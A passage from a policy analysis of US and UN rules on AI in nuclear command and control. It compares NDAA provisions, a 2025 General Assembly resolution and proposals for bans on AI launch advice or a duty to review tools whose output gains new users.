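Congress addressed AI in nuclear decisions in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets military policy. The text is reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. In the first of the section's two parts, Congress gives its opinion that AI could strengthen early warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient and improve the modelling of how weapons function. It adds that particular care is needed to avoid making the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

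The second part makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three ways this could happen: through the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the loss of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section does not assign any office to check compliance, require a report or set a penalty.

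Section 1638 thus protects the end of the process better than the beginning. It would clearly cover software that authenticated launch orders, but it might not cover software that chose among strike options, because a person would still have to carry out the president's decision. Congress even listed planning and early warning among the promising uses of AI. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, also says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Encode calls the provision the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, although the 2022 posture review had already promised a human in the loop.

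The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, seems to add little on this point. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists no AI rule among the act's notable nuclear provisions. The Institute for Law & AI picks out several general AI provisions, including a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, but none specific to nuclear command.

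Congress can be much stricter with the nuclear force. In the same act, it wrote into permanent law a ban on deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles and ordered the Air Force to report every year on the new B-21 bomber, with costs and milestones broken down into six-month steps. A similar report on who uses the missile programme's AI tools would be a modest addition.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026 in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight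 days before the committee finished its work. The word "for" could be read to cover advice on a launch decision, but the omission of targeting suggests that the committee meant something narrower.

Gillibrand's version would cover part of the planning function, where the invented fault forecasts first affect a strike option. But her ban might not apply to them, because the forecaster only makes a missile appear unavailable and does not choose a target.

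The same draft sets rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in general, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of both. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind how they select targets, and let operators intervene. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that they work as expected under realistic conditions, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

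An incident repository would help with some dangers of function creep. If a software update made 39 working missiles appear unavailable, as in the earlier example, somebody should report it. But when planners start reading an accurate maintenance forecast, nothing has failed, so there is no incident to record.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents across the Pentagon, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Negotiators could drop the nuclear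 prohibition, and if this Congress does not finish the bill, the next Congress will have to start again.

### The UN resolution of 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked them to inform relevant forums, voluntarily and without harming national security, about the measures they had taken.

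The demand is broader than the 2022 paper because it covers whole systems and has no exception for actions that a government considers less than critical. But it is not binding and does not define control or oversight. The preamble credits only France and Britain with the 2022 wording, although the United States joined them in the paper. It quotes the United States only for the narrower statement with China.

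No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The commentary also summarises the reasons several of these states gave.

The United States, Britain and France said they could not support a text that left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. The complaint is accurate, since the preamble mentions opportunities for AI in verifying disarmament but none in early warning or communications. But the omission does not fully explain their votes, because all three had already promised something close to the text's main demand. They may also have been unwilling to extend their promise about critical actions to every system in the command network, though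 that is an inference.

Russia argued that it was premature for the Assembly to discuss the issue before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. This objection to the forum does not show whether Russia would accept the limit itself. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear states, according to RSIS.

Pakistan made the objection most relevant to function creep. It said that the resolution overlooked risks beyond the command systems, and that states differ in how they manage those systems and what they disclose about them. The earlier example of software that miscounts missile launchers in a conventional war supports the first point, because leaders could receive the wrong count even if humans fully controlled every nuclear command system.

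A second resolution, on military AI in general, drew much less opposition, passing by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Only four nuclear-armed states voted against it: Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea. France and Britain therefore seem willing to discuss military AI at the UN, at least when the text does not address nuclear command. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, but it now objected that the text risked leading towards "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

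### Functions left open to creep

The table compares the texts by what they cover and which functions they leave open.

| Text | What people must control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Nuclear weapons, at the political level | Most staff work, including warning, planning and maintenance |
| Three-power paper and US posture review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Any use that officials do not consider critical |
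| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Maintenance, monitoring, planning, advice and the transmission of orders |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Execution of the president's decision, along with safeguards on weapons and orders | Monitoring, planning and advice |
| UN resolution, 2025 | All command, control and communications systems | Neighbouring conventional systems, and perhaps maintenance |
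| Senate committee draft, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Targeting and other planning, monitoring and maintenance |

It is unclear whether the UN resolution covers AI used for maintenance, because definitions of nuclear command, control and communications differ. RSIS includes force management in its definition, so the resolution's demand would apply to AI that predicts faults. A government that followed the Joint Chiefs' doctrine could argue that maintenance is a separate kind of support.

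The hypothetical wing's forecasts could probably reach strike planners without any government admitting a breach. The three-power paper comes closest to covering them, but officials would find a breach only if they decided that the status record had become critical to informing a decision and that a mechanic's confirmation was too little human involvement.

The same gap exists for work already under way. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it analyse and interpret vast streams of data. The statement does not show that AI informs nuclear options, because the command also has conventional work. If AI did inform them, the practice would be compatible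 with every text in the table as long as people remained involved, and outsiders could not judge how meaningful that involvement was.

### Why limits are hard to verify

States have usually agreed to limit nuclear weapons only when they could check on one another. That practice is in trouble, since New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. Lin argues that AI would be much harder to limit by treaty than nuclear weapons, even if governments wanted to.

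Lin argues that satellites can observe missile silos, submarines under construction and test flights, but not AI development, which happens indoors, much of it in civilian companies. On-site inspectors would do little better, because they cannot tell what a computer is doing without examining the code that is actually running on it, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". A state that signed it would also give up useful capabilities without knowing whether its rival had done the same.

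As a hypothetical example, suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is breaking an agreement. If inspectors would miss a hidden silo only 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 1%. If they would miss disguised software 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers it only to about 18%.

Function creep makes verification harder, because a tool's use may change while its code stays the same. An inspector would need access logs, email lists and planning procedures to discover that planners used the missile wing's forecasts. No nuclear state is likely to show these to a rival, since they could reveal which missiles do not work.

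Lin's argument is strongest for AI that threatens another country's forces, such as software that finds submarines. Each side wants the other to give it up, and a state that secretly kept it could gain a decisive advantage. But a state has reason to limit AI advice on its own launches even if its rival does not, because letting unreviewed forecasts into its strike plans mainly endangers itself. Lin accepts this distinction and thinks states are much better placed to manage the risks of their own AI through restraint.

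The distinction is not complete, however. A government may believe that AI lets it decide faster than its rival, and would then see a limit as giving up a military advantage. Shanahan adds that merely believing a rival has put AI into its nuclear command, or is thinking of reducing human oversight, could be destabilising. A government that limits its own use of AI does little to prevent that fear if its rivals cannot see the limits.

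### Measures that need less verification

Governments can still take several useful steps without inspections. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for cooperative agreements that would turn the political principle of human control into operational safeguards. Such agreements could begin with unilateral rules. A state could publish which functions it allows AI to perform, which office approves new functions, and which changes need approval. Other states could confirm that the rule exists, and domestic legislators or auditors could check whether the military follows it. The main weakness of a unilateral rule is that a later government can withdraw it.

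Shared definitions would help governments understand what others have promised. Two states might both pledge human control of early warning, even though one requires an officer to approve every assessment and the other only lets an officer switch the software off. They could discover this difference without revealing how any sensor works. According to RSIS, the definitions of control and oversight remained unsettled after the UN vote. But diplomats might agree on a definition so loose that both practices satisfy it.

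Officials could also exchange review practices. American officers might explain how they trace critical signals in weapon software, and ask whether another military reviews a tool when new people start to use it. Shanahan wants discussions at several levels, from talks between governments to informal ones among outside experts, who can speak more freely but cannot commit their governments. Even a state that said little could learn something, because its own reviewers may not have thought to ask who reads a tool's output.

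The most direct response to function creep would be for governments to notify each other when their tools take on new functions. A government might tell others that, from next year, software will draft its daily reports of force status and an officer will approve each one. Such notices could build on the UN resolution's request for voluntary information, although that request concerns policies and safeguards rather than individual tools.

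Such a notice could show a rival where to plant false data, or cause alarm if it arrived during a crisis. A government could also send a false notice without being found out. Notices in broad categories, such as "AI now assists with force status", would give a rival less help in planting false data but would also be less informative. Preparing notices might be more useful than sending them, because officials would have to ask their own commands which tools had acquired new users.

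The 2025 votes suggest that the UN is an unpromising place to start. The United States objects to global governance of AI, and Russia wants the nuclear states to talk first. A small group of nuclear states might more easily agree on definitions or a format for notices, but governments without nuclear weapons would have little influence over the result.

### A ban on advice or a duty to review

Governments that want stronger domestic rules have two main choices. They could ban AI software from recommending whether, when or how to use nuclear weapons. Or they could require a review of every expansion of a tool's role, as operators of American nuclear plants must review certain changes before making them.

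The case for banning AI launch recommendations begins with the leader, who may have ten minutes to decide, cannot test the recommendation against what would have happened otherwise, and may defer to a machine that has usually been right. Telling the leader to stay sceptical is a weak safeguard. A ban removes the recommendation, and it is hard to erode through small steps because software either recommends a launch option or does not. Shanahan, who wants careful study before most restrictions, accepts that outright prohibitions may prove necessary where the combined effects of AI are bad enough. In September 2025 he also judged language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. That objection may weaken as models improve, but the leader would still have little time and no way to test the recommendation.

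Opponents can argue that a ban could forbid good advice. Software might detect that an alarm matches a faulty sensor and recommend waiting, which is the advice a leader would most need. Drafters could limit the ban to recommendations to fire, but a leader used to being advised to wait might then take the absence of that advice as a reason to fire.

A ban on launch recommendations is also easy to satisfy without changing much. Lin's automated chain could stop one step before a recommendation and report "attack confirmed, 97%", and the leader would depend on the software just as heavily. The ban would not apply to fault forecasts, because a maintenance tool never recommends a launch.

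A duty to review would apply to maintenance and monitoring tools. When planners asked for access to a tool's output, somebody would have to decide whether a forecast meant for mechanics was good enough for a strike plan. Reviewers could let planners use records of confirmed faults but not unchecked forecasts, a distinction most bans are too broad to make. The military would keep the benefits of better maintenance and fewer false alarms.

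The duty depends on reviewers, who can fail. Suppose a programme proposes five dangerous expansions over several years, and reviewers have a 20% chance of wrongly approving each one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one expansion gets through is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Reviewers may also copy the previous assessment, or never hear about a change because nobody recognised it as a change. A series of individually reasonable approvals could also produce the chain that Lin describes, with no people left in it.

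For function creep, the duty is more useful than the ban, because maintenance and monitoring tools gain influence long before anyone would call their output launch advice. A narrow ban is still worth having because reviewers could not waive it. It would also apply to a government that wanted to automate launch on purpose, which a review might approve. The ban should forbid software to recommend firing, and require that leaders always have at least one human assessment of the evidence that does not depend on the software's output. The second requirement is needed because the "97%" report does not recommend firing, so the first alone would allow it.

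The US Congress could enact such a duty without waiting for other countries. It already requires the Air Force to report in detail on the B-21. It could require a similar classified report each year on AI in the missile programme, listing every group that has started using a tool's output, the decision they use it for and the office that reviewed the change.
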